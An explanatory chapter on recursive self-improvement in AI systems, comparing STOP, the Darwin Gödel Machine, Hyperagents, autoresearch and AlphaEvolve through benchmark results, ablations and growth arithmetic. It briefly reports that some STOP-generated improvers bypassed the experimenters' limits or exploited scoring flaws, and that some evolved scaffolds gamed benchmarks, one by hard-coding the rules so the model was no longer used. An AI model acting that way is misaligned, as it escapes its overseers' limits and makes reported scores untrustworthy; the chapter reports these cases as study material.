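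Hu and Tang (2026) prove in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that this happens when all rewrites are equally harmful and each round uses a fresh test. They also had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version. When the loops chose rewrites by their scores on 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The evidence for inflated scores is stronger than the evidence for a decline in real performance, which appeared in some exploratory runs but not in the preregistered ones.

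A recent experiment gives a similar result to STOP's with much stronger models. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (Xue and Yang, 2026), one model, the optimiser, improved written instructions for a second. The optimiser either decided what to test, what to change and when to stop, or followed a fixed procedure called SkillOpt. The second model was always the small Qwen3.5-4B, and the table shows its final scores on a mathematics test and a question-answering test.

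| Optimiser | Mathematics, own procedure | Mathematics, fixed | Questions, own procedure | Questions, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Could not run | 55.7% | Could not run | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 49.2% | 58.9% | 68.1% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.3% | 61.3% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The starting scores were 30.7% in mathematics and 66.9% on the questions. The weakest optimiser therefore improved one set of instructions a lot and made the other slightly worse. Whether a model is good enough to run an improvement loop depends on the task and on how much of the procedure people have already worked out for it. This loop isn't recursive, because the optimiser doesn't change.

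### What GPT-4 invented

GPT-4 most often proposed beam search, in which the improver keeps a few of the best solutions and tries to improve each of them. Other proposals included:

- genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate solutions
- improving a program one function at a time
- simulated annealing, which accepts some worse solutions early on to avoid getting stuck
- treating different search settings as slot machines, and spending more on those that have paid out.

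Programmers had used all these methods for decades, but GPT-4 devised ways to apply them to a language model. Some of its designs resembled scaffolds that researchers published only after its training data ended in September 2021. Many of the genetic algorithms were useless because they changed characters at random, which nearly always breaks a program. The better ones used the language model to make the changes. Some of the generated programs bypassed the experimenters' limits or exploited flaws in the scoring, somewhat like H59 in EURISKO.

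The paper prints an improver that emerged after ten rounds. It keeps the three best solutions, varies the temperature and stops after three failures in a row. It also includes the original solution in the comparison, so unlike the seed, it can't return a solution that scored worse than the original.

However, it never asks the model to improve the better solutions it has saved. It writes its request once, before the search starts, and includes only the original solution. In effect, it repeats the same question at different temperatures and keeps the best answer. This flaw could survive because û measures only results.

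Zelikman and colleagues report that the changes tended to become smaller and less creative over the rounds, and later ones often added details such as caching. There were exceptions, such as the idea of alternating between cautious and adventurous requests, which first appeared in the seventh round of the ten-round run.

### Transfer to new tasks

The researchers tested one of the better improvers, produced by four rounds of self-improvement, on five other tasks to see whether the gains were specific to the parity puzzle.

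| Task | Initial solution | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT (meeting a list of logical conditions) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut (dividing a network in two) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

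The rewritten improver did better than the seed on all five tasks, which is good evidence that it had become a better improver in general. While rewriting it, the model never saw the parity puzzle, only a template with blanks for the task and solution.

But some of the gain probably comes from extra computation. The improved improver sends its request at three temperatures instead of one, so it gets about three times as many candidates. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that each 3-SAT candidate either solves everything or fails completely. The seed fails 78.8% of the time, so tripling its candidates would reduce the failure rate to 0.788³, or 49%. The score would then rise from 21% to 51%, which is a little over half of the measured gain.

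Zelikman and colleagues tested a hand-written improver on the original puzzle. It used its whole budget and always continued from the best solution so far. It scored 64.2%, compared with 61% for the seed. They didn't report this comparison for the five new tasks.

The same question arises with newer systems. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* argues that automatically improved scaffolds should have to beat simpler ways of using the same amount of computation. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) finds that in many settings, much of the gain comes from extra computation or from overfitting, meaning changes that help only on the tasks used to select them.

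### The ceiling set by a frozen model

STOP can rewrite its scaffold but not GPT-4, so it seems that its progress must eventually stop. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, state this formally. If a score can't go above some maximum B and each round adds a gain ηₜ, then all the gains together satisfy

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − starting score.

An improver that starts at 61% on a test capped at 100% can gain at most 39 percentage points, however many rounds it runs. If it runs forever and no round lowers its score, the gains per round must shrink towards zero.

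This would also hold if the model improved, because it follows from the test having a maximum score. To derive a ceiling from the model being frozen, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume, as they acknowledge, that no scaffold the model can build will take it past a certain level. They also suggest that a better scaffold can extend what a frozen model can do before it reaches that level. For example, an agent might write a testing tool and then use it to make repairs that it couldn't check before.

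The ceiling depends heavily on how many attempts the budget allows. Suppose a model writes a perfect parity solver once in every 1,000 attempts. With 25 attempts it has a 2.5% chance of finding one, and with 3,000 it has a 95% chance. A better scaffold might make each attempt more likely to succeed. But if the chance is one in a trillion, no practical number of attempts will be enough, whereas a better model might write the solver on its first attempt.

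More attempts also help only if the evaluator can recognise a good one. STOP needs a quick automatic score, and most later systems need something similar. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 45 recent self-improving systems and found that 69% relied on targets a machine can check, such as software tests or answer keys.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found some evidence of how much the model itself matters. They gave two Claude models four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems. The stronger model solved 85% to 89% of them and the weaker one 44% to 49%, while changing the feedback between rounds made no detectable difference. The stronger model's average gain fell from 15.6 percentage points to 6.8 and then 2.9 over successive rounds. This doesn't prove that it was nearing its ceiling, because the loop dropped each problem once it was solved, leaving fewer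 and harder problems for later rounds. The researchers proposed a better test, holding the model fixed while varying the scaffold, but didn't run it.

STOP doesn't settle the matter either. Its changes may have shrunk because GPT-4 had few improvements left to suggest, because the easy improvements came first, or because a ten-bit puzzle left little to improve. Zelikman and colleagues didn't think its scaffolds were better than those hand-designed by experts. But they expected that a later system could also fine-tune, or further train, the language model in the loop, in which case L would no longer be fixed.

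## Agents that edit their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents

Systems newer than STOP let an agent edit everything around its language model, including its tools, its prompts and the order of its steps. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a coding agent and had it rewrite its own code. Schmidhuber's design requires a proof that each change would help. The researchers considered this impossible in practice for such an agent, so their system tests each change instead. It also keeps a population of agents, which is why the name refers to Darwin.

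### An archive of agents

The first agent is a small program around a frozen language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. At the start, it is the only agent in the archive. Each round then goes like this:

1. A fixed rule picks a parent from the archive.
2. A language model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it attempted, then proposes one general improvement, written up as a feature request.
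3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks, which shows whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more.
5. A child that still works joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The rule in step 1 favours agents with high scores and few children. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a follow-up led by the same researcher, give the formula for a very similar rule. An agent with score a and n working children gets the weight

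w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n),

where m is the average of the three best scores. Its chance of becoming the next parent is its share of the total weight. For an archive of four agents with invented scores, the chances are:

| Agent | Score | Children so far | Chance of being the next parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| Second | 45% | 1 | 32% |
| Third | 40% | 0 | 49% |
| Original | 20% | 2 | 3% |

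The best agent is not the most likely to be picked for the next change, because the system has already tried four ways of changing it. Even the original agent keeps a small chance of being picked. Keeping lower-scoring agents eligible turned out to be useful in the main run, where two agents in the line leading to the eventual winner scored below their parents, at rounds 4 and 56. A system that kept only improvements would have abandoned that line at round 4.

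### Better tools around the same model

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench (real problems in Python projects) and Polyglot (programming tasks in several languages). On SWE-bench, the original agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best agent found solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but 30.7% is the better estimate because the search selected that agent by its score on those 50 tasks. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

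Many of the changes were ordinary software engineering. The original agent could view or replace files only as a whole, while later versions could view selected lines and replace a single piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best, so part of the rise may come from extra computation.

The SWE-bench winner also outperformed the original agent when both ran on other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the winner solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it solved 33.0%, compared with 23.0%. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, although it had never seen a Polyglot task during the search. The Polyglot winner scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original agent.

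The researchers also tested the system with parts removed. When the original agent did all the editing, scores rose early and then flattened out. When they removed the archive, so that each agent edited the latest working version, the system made very little progress because a bad edit also damaged the agent that would make the next edit.

The system could not edit its language model, the benchmark, the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the prompt for step 2. People had written that prompt, which asks what to improve, specifically for coding agents.

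The design assumes that an agent with a better coding score is also better at rewriting itself. This is plausible because rewriting itself is a coding task, but a higher score doesn't guarantee better self-rewriting. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which evaluates agents by their descendants' performance, found better agents than earlier methods on both benchmarks in less time.

The assumption is much less plausible outside coding, because an agent that gets better at writing poems won't necessarily get better at editing its own source code.

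### Making the improver editable

*Hyperagents*, released in March 2026 and substantially revised in November, addresses this problem. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent carries out tasks, and the improver, or "meta agent", edits both parts. The improver starts with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the codebase. It has access to earlier agents, their results and the number of rounds left. If it finds a better way to decide what to change, it can write that into its own code.

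The evaluator, the tasks, the language model and the number of rounds remain fixed. The rule for choosing parents also remains fixed, except in a preliminary experiment.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the median score over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, which Zhang and colleagues describe as comparable to the earlier system. Making the improver editable therefore brought no visible advantage in coding, where the old assumption works best.

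They then ran the system for 100 rounds on two other tasks at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. During the search, the robot had to learn to walk forward. In the final test, it had to get its body as high as possible, so the agent had to write a reward function for a goal that was not used in the search.

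They ran every method five times. The table gives the median on the final test, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Same, with a fixed improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Same, with no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
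| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Same, with its fixed prompt rewritten by people for these tasks | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 overstates the improvement, because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some of the early progress came from fixing the format. A fairer starting point is the score of a coin toss, which would be about 0.5, since we can work out from one agent's stored notes that about half the papers in its sample had been accepted. The best existing reviewing agent in the paper's comparison scored 0.630. The final score is therefore about 0.21 above chance and 0.08 above the best existing agent.

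The format problem also affects the comparisons. A median of 0.0 means at least three of the five runs ended at zero, and an agent that answers yes-or-no questions in a usable format would almost never get them all wrong. So the paper-review column mostly shows which methods reliably fixed the format.

The robot column is more informative. The median rose by 0.153 with a fixed improver and by 0.312, about twice as much, with an editable one. A standard reward function based directly on height scores 0.348, but it tends to leave the robot standing as tall as it can, while the hyperagents' reward functions nearly always taught it to jump.

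Both differences from the fixed improver were statistically significant, though based on only five runs. The improvement over the version with the rewritten prompt was not significant on either task. Hyperagents may therefore have done no better than the old system adapted by hand, but it did not need people to adapt it.

### Measuring the improver by what it produces

A task score can rise even when the improver stays fixed, as the robot results show, so a rising score doesn't show that the improver has improved. To test that, we need to give improvers from different stages the same job.

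*Hyperagents* introduces a measure for this, called improvement@k. Take an improver M and a starting task agent A. Freeze M, so that it can change task agents but not itself, and let it produce up to k new task agents from A and its descendants. Choose the best of these on a set of validation tasks. Then

improvement@k = test score of the chosen agent − test score of A.

If A scores 0.40 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.55, M's improvement@50 is 0.15.

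Zhang and colleagues applied this to grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, a task none of the improvers had worked on. The score is how often the agent's grade agrees with an expert's. They transferred whole hyperagents from the earlier runs on paper review and robots, and also each of the two parts separately.

| Transferred from the earlier runs | Improvement@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
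| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Improver only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Nearly all the benefit came from the improver. This is the best evidence in the paper that the system got better at improving agents, not just at reviewing papers and training robots. Improvers from the Darwin Gödel Machine with the rewritten prompt scored 0.0 on the same test.

The transferred improvers had learned to record the scores of successive versions and keep notes on what had gone wrong, which is useful for improving almost any agent. In one note, an improver recorded that version 66 of a reviewing agent was accepting 94% of papers and that its accuracy had dropped to 52%, from 61% two versions earlier. It attributed this to over-correction in the previous round's changes. The next entry describes a new prompt with explicit grounds for rejection.

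However, the starting grader also scored zero because of its format, so improvement@50 again mixes fixing the format with learning to grade. The advantage also shrank when every improver could rewrite itself. After 200 rounds, runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. Earlier experience gave the system a head start, but there is little sign that it raised the level the system could eventually reach.

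Another experiment avoids the format problem by starting from a working grader, ProofAutoGrader, which people had designed for this benchmark. The grader scored 0.670 on the test tasks, and after 200 rounds with a transferred improver, the best agent scored 0.700. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601, while the average size of the grading errors barely changed, from 0.178 to 0.175. The gains are 3 percentage points on the test tasks and 4 on the full benchmark, compared with 63 in the table.

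Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", which remains the long-term motivation for the work. Showing acceleration would require a series of improvers, each better than the last, with gains that grow or take less time at each step. Their transfer experiment compares only two stages, before and after.

### Two controls for recursion

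*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, October 2026), a robotics review, sets two stricter tests for recursion. First, an improver must get better at dealing with new failures because of what it learned from earlier repairs. Second, the improved improver must use what it has learned to produce its own next improvement.

They describe two controls, which answer different questions:

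- A **fixed-improver control** repeats the experiment with the initial improver throughout, while the rest of the system changes as usual. If the full system does better, revising the improver helped. This doesn't show which of the things it had learned made the difference.
- A **frozen-knowledge control** keeps the improver but withholds what it has learned since some earlier point, such as its notes. If it does worse without the notes, they were useful.

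For the second link, the improver revises itself twice from the same records of past repairs, once with its acquired knowledge and once without. The revision made with the knowledge has to beat both the other revision and the improver that made it:

score(revised with knowledge) > max[score(unrevised), score(revised without knowledge)].

Suppose an improver typically raises an agent's score by 10 points, and after it revises itself using notes from earlier rounds, the new version raises scores by 13. To test whether the extra gain is recursive, the original improver can also revise itself without the notes. If that version also raises scores by 13, the extra gain came from abilities the language model already had. If it raises them by only 11, two of the three extra points depend on what the improver learned.

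The *Hyperagents* runs with a fixed improver are a control of the first kind. The transfer experiment comes close to testing the first link, because it compares an early and a late improver on new tasks with the same starting agent and the same number of rounds. But it replaces the whole improver, so it can't separate the value of particular knowledge from that of other code changes. The paper's main experiments don't test the second link.

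Such a test would be expensive. Three improvers, with five runs of 50 rounds each, would have to build 750 new agents to test only one step of recursion. The test would be harder to run on robots, because each trial takes time and wears out the hardware. Luo and colleagues found no robot study that had isolated a gain due to recursion.

### Evolving a scaffold or trying more often

A much simpler alternative to self-improvement is to use the same computation to let the original agent try each task several times. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Each method had five attempts or rounds per task. The table shows averages over three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. The agents had tests to check their answers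 only in the second column, where a task counts as solved if any attempt passed.

| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Evolving one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Revising the scaffold separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

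Independent attempts scored higher than evolving a shared scaffold in both columns. In the second column, most of the evolved scaffold's apparent gain comes from having five attempts, since on a single attempt it averaged 69.7%, about 2 points more than the original.

This comparison somewhat understates the value of evolution, because a better scaffold can be reused, while extra attempts have to be repeated on every new task. Suppose a search tests 80 agents on 60 tasks each, or 4,800 attempts. If the winner does as well in one attempt as the original does in five, it saves four attempts per task and makes up for the search after 1,200 new tasks. But it saves those attempts only if the scaffold also helps on new tasks. When Wang and colleagues evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks and tested them on 34 others, the average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

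They tested a method called Agentic Harness Engineering, in which the improver does not change, and ran it for only five rounds. Their result therefore doesn't show that the Darwin Gödel Machine or Hyperagents would lose the same comparison, though it does show why both should be tested that way. The Darwin Gödel Machine's winning agent makes several attempts per task, and its reported score of 50.0% is compared with the score of an original agent that doesn't.

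Testing on new tasks from the same benchmark may not reveal overfitting either. *Harness-Delta Attribution* examined 21 cases in which an evolved scaffold clearly raised the score. On average, overfitting accounted for at least 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. In one multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, many questions included an option saying that another answer was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. That option was right every time it appeared during the search, and three methods found the pattern. One resulting agent correctly answered all 53 test questions that had this option, but only 22 of the 71 that didn't.

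In another case, a scaffold for a small language model grew from 66 lines to 503 and solved every household task in a text-based simulation. By then, a stronger model had written the benchmark's rules into the code, and the scaffold no longer called the small model.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer from SWE-bench to Polyglot is better evidence than a test on new tasks from the same benchmark, because the two benchmarks are built differently and shortcuts are less likely to carry over. The transfer doesn't rule out extra computation as an explanation.

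Evolving a scaffold does beat keeping it fixed in some settings. Wang and colleagues also tested ARC-AGI-3, a collection of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. They gave each method the same budget of 2,000 actions per game and scored it on how efficiently it played compared with people. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could revise its memory, skills and tools as it played. GPT-5.6 Terra's average rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools for tasks such as comparing consecutive frames of a game.

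Wang and colleagues suggest that these games suit scaffold evolution because they are hard and unfamiliar and give detailed feedback. Scaffold evolution can help less on Terminal-Bench, since a strong model with a basic prompt and command-line access can already solve most of the tasks it is capable of solving. However, the agents revised their scaffolds separately for each game, so these results don't show whether a scaffold that improved in one game would do any better in the next.

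## Autoresearch: a three-file loop that improves the training of a model

The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents edited the code around a language model but did not change the model. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, released a program in which an agent edits the code that trains a language model. Training starts with a network of mostly random numbers. The training code feeds the network large amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the network predicts the text better.

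### One file to edit

As Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, explains, the system has only three files that matter:

- prepare.py downloads the text and contains the function that scores a model. Nobody edits it.
- train.py, about 630 lines long, contains the design of a small language model and the procedure for training it. The agent may change anything in it.
- program.md contains instructions for the agent in plain English. A person writes and revises them.

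The agent can be any coding agent, such as Claude or Codex. Each round goes like this:

1. The agent reads the results so far and edits train.py.
2. The script trains a new model from scratch for five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).
3. The script scores the model on text that it didn't see in training.
4. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

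This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

The score is in bits per byte, and lower is better. If the model gave a probability of 1/16 to a four-byte piece of text that did come next, that piece costs log₂ 16 = 4 bits, or 1 bit per byte. In general,

bits per byte = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + …) / number of bytes,

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the pieces that actually appeared.

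*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which uses the same task, forbids its agent from changing the scoring function, time limit or data, or from installing new software.

The fixed time limit makes very different designs comparable, but it also ties the results to the hardware. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, reports that the agent kept an edit that halved the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. This fits more adjustments into five minutes, but the best amount of text per adjustment may be different on a slower GPU.

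### 700 experiments in two days

VentureBeat reports that in one overnight run the agent ran 126 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a 2.8% drop. Karpathy then left an agent working on a 12-layer model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped.

Karpathy applied the agent's changes to a 24-layer model. The *Leaderboard* of nanochat, his larger training project, records how long eight GPUs take to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of 22 tests. The changes cut this time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or by 11%. Karpathy had thought the project was already well tuned.

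With so many experiments, some changes will look good by luck. If 1% of useless changes pass the test, about 7 out of 680 will pass alongside the 20 or so good ones. One user asked Karpathy whether this many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation text through overfitting.

The move to a larger model is a good check on this, because the loop doesn't select changes by their effect on the 22 tests. Before the changes, seven identical training runs scored between 0.251 and 0.268 on those tests and averaged 0.257. Three of the seven fell below GPT-2's score of 0.2565. After the changes, five runs averaged 0.269 despite the shorter training, so most of the gain seems to be real.

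### Smaller gains, and gains out of reach

Some evidence suggests that the gains shrink. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* gives figures for two overnight sessions that started from the same score, 0.9979. The first reached 0.9773 after 89 experiments, an improvement of 0.0206. The second applied the main discoveries of the first straight away and reached 0.9697 after 126 experiments, so its own search added only about 0.0076, or about a quarter as much per experiment. A short warm-up at the start of training, which had helped earlier, didn't help when the agent tried it again.

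Two sessions are not much evidence, but a search that finds the easy changes first would produce this pattern.

The file the agent can't edit also matters. A few days before the 11% gain, Karpathy switched nanochat to a different collection of training text, which another user had found to work better. The record fell 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, mostly because of the new text. The public version of autoresearch could not have found this improvement, because its rules forbid changing the data.

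Other people have run the same kind of loop. *AutoScientists* (2026) gave the task to teams of agents running on Claude Sonnet. The teams started at 0.9948 and found seven improvements. Some fitted more training steps into the five minutes, while others enlarged the model or made each step more effective. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) used GLM-4.7 and found that a team of expert agents improved more slowly at first than simpler arrangements, because discussion took time away from training runs. According to Kahn's *The Karpathy Loop* (2026), Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19% gain on company data after 37 experiments.

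Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger test from May 2026, in which two agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, carried out about 10,000 training runs in a public contest. Entrants try to reach a target score in as few training steps as possible by changing the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model's numbers) and a few related settings. Results have to clear a statistical threshold, so a lucky run doesn't count.

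The Claude agent's best result was 3,100 steps early in the first session, 3,040 in the second and 2,930 in the third, compared with a human record of 2,990. The gain between sessions grew from 60 steps to 110, but people had overtaken the agents before the third session, and the agents then built on the methods they had published. Prime Intellect also ran a session in which every idea had to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they needed new human records to keep improving.

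METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI agents can do, studied another branch of the same contest. Between May 2024 and March 2026, people submitted 77 records that cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. An AI agent shares credit with a person for four of the records. METR rated the ideas in all four as shallow or moderate, but found them similar to recent human ideas. Nobody has published how many failed attempts preceded these four records.

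An agent limited to such ideas could still achieve a lot. METR attributes about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up to shallow and moderate ideas. But many of the early ideas came from published research, and contestants can adopt each of those only once.

### The agent stays the same

*autoresearch* (2026), in An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, calls the system the smallest honest example of recursive self-improvement on a real training task. But as Kahn points out, the agent is adjusting a different, much smaller model rather than itself. After 700 experiments the small model predicts text better, but it can't write a training script, and it never replaces the agent.

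The agent sees a growing record of past results, which may help it choose its next experiment. But the language model behind it stays the same, and the instructions change only if a person edits them. Autoresearch is therefore iterative improvement. It will work better with a stronger agent, but that strength will have come from outside the loop.

Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically search through model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker, because autoresearch uses a language model that can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. Autoresearch does have a better improver, but both approaches leave the improver fixed.

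Autoresearch could become recursive in two obvious ways. One is to let an agent rewrite program.md and judge each version by the progress that results. *An Open Book* describes a successor, Bilevel Autoresearch, that adds an outer loop to rewrite the search method. The other way is to use the discoveries to train the next version of the agent's own model. Karpathy expects all the leading AI companies to do this, with many agents tuning small models and passing the most promising ideas up to larger ones. He acknowledges that the process is much more complicated at that scale, where the training code is far longer than 630 lines.

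### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google DeepMind had already completed a loop of the second kind in 2025. Its system AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, the company's main family of language models, to write and improve programs. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the system stores earlier programs and their scores in a database. It includes some of these in a request to Gemini, which proposes changes. Automatic tests score the new programs, and the results go back into the database.

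One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up a program that multiplies large grids of numbers, an operation used constantly in training Gemini. The chips do this faster if the program first divides the grids into blocks, but the best block size depends on the shape of the grids and many details of the hardware. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one, using half of a collection of real grid shapes to guide the search and the other half to test the result. A bad rule could only waste time, because block size doesn't affect the answer.

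The new rule made the multiplication program 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Finding it took days of automated experiments rather than months of engineering work. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the models that benefited include the ones AlphaEvolve itself uses.

We can estimate from these two figures how much time this improvement could save at most. A program that is 23% faster takes 1/1.23, or 81%, of its previous time. If saving 19% of the program's time saves 1% of total training time, the program must account for about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5%. If AlphaEvolve achieved the same 23% speedup in every part of training, the total would fall by 19%.

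This loop comes much closer to recursion than autoresearch, because it affects the training of the model that does the improving. But like the self-applied compiler's second pass, faster training only produces the same result sooner or more cheaply. AlphaEvolve would become a better improver only if Google spent the savings on something such as more training or experiments, and the result was better at finding the next improvement. Novikov and colleagues don't report measuring this. They call the gains "moderate" and say the feedback takes months.

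AlphaEvolve also improves its own requests to Gemini during a search. When the researchers switched this off on a mathematical task, AlphaEvolve did worse. This is a more direct case of an improver getting better, although the improvement happens within a single search and doesn't change Gemini.

Later users had to watch for overfitting. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how its researchers typically used AlphaEvolve to design safety monitors. They ran a small search, found that results on separate data lagged behind the score being optimised, and worked out why before running a larger one.

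### Ten rounds of 1%

Suppose each new version of Gemini finds another 1% saving in training time. After ten rounds, training takes

0.99¹⁰ = 0.904

of the original time, a saving of 9.6%. Halving the training time would take 69 rounds. With four rounds a year, that is about 17 years.

Faster training could also shorten the rounds. If training took up the whole of each round, and each round were 1% shorter than the last, ten rounds would take as long as 9.56 of the original ones. At four rounds a year, this would save about six weeks over two and a half years.

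For comparison, METR cites two estimates that better methods have reduced the computation needed to train a GPT-2-level model by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over two and a half years, that compounds to a factor of about 3.5, whereas ten rounds of 1% improvement give a factor of 1.1. The total cost has fallen faster, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2019, according to an estimate by Karpathy that Willison (2026) quotes. A steady 1% every three months would therefore add little to the progress already under way. To match the estimates that METR cites, the loop would have to find a 1% improvement about once a week.

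The total depends mostly on whether the gain per round changes. Here are three possibilities that all start with the same 1%:

| Gain per round | Saving after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every round | 1% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Stays at 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| Grows by half every round | 1% | 12.6% | 72.8% |

Only the last row resembles the start of an explosion. A model that trains faster would not be enough to produce it, because each new model would also have to find savings 50% larger than its predecessor did, in code that its predecessor had already improved.

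The published figures for Gemini cover only the first column. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year after the launch, reports that the company now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design its AI chips, which would be fixed in most of the smaller systems. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, and Google Cloud still cites the original 1%.

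## What the cases share, and whether improvement has a threshold

Here are the seven cases side by side, with a column for where each loop gets information that it didn't start with.

| Case | What changes | What stays fixed | What judges a change | Source of new information | Gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-applied compiler | Its machine code | Its optimising rules | Nothing; it keeps every result | None, unless people add rules or profiles | One gain, then none |
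| Formal models (Mahoney's counter, Wang's search) | The counter; the program doing the search | The rewriting rule; the set of programs | A goal or score set in advance | None; the scores | Constant for ever; irregular until it finds the best program |
| Gödel machine | Any of its code | Hardware, clock, incoming data | A proof from its axioms | Observations | Nobody has a working one to measure |
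| EURISKO | Its concepts and rules, including rules about rules | Its main loop and a protected part of its code | Simulations, its own scoring, and Lenat | Simulations and Lenat | Shrank, by Lenat's account |
| STOP | The code of the improver | The language model, the tasks, the scoring | Average score on the tasks | The language model and the scores | Positive at first with GPT-4, negative on average with GPT-3.5 |
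| Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents | The agent's code; in Hyperagents, the improver too | The language model and the benchmarks | Benchmark scores | The language model and records of past attempts | Uneven, sometimes negative, with a large total |
| Autoresearch | The code that trains another model | The agent, the data, the time limit | Score on unseen text | The agent's language model and the training runs | Smaller in the second of two overnight sessions |

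No one has measured, in any of these cases, gains that kept growing without human help. The closest case is the public training contest, where one agent's gains grew between sessions, but only after it picked up new methods from human entrants.

Some of the shrinkage occurs because the tests have a maximum score. Mahoney's counter has no maximum score, so this doesn't affect it, but it is probably the least useful program in the table.

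Recursion doesn't separate the loops that did well from the ones that stalled. *What Improves, Who Drives It* writes one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ),

where X is the thing being improved, I is the improver and Φ is the feedback it receives. The improvement is recursive if I gets better too. EURISKO and STOP were recursive and their progress slowed. Autoresearch is only iterative, yet its changes sped up Karpathy's larger training project. Even Hyperagents made about half of its progress on the robot task with a fixed improver.

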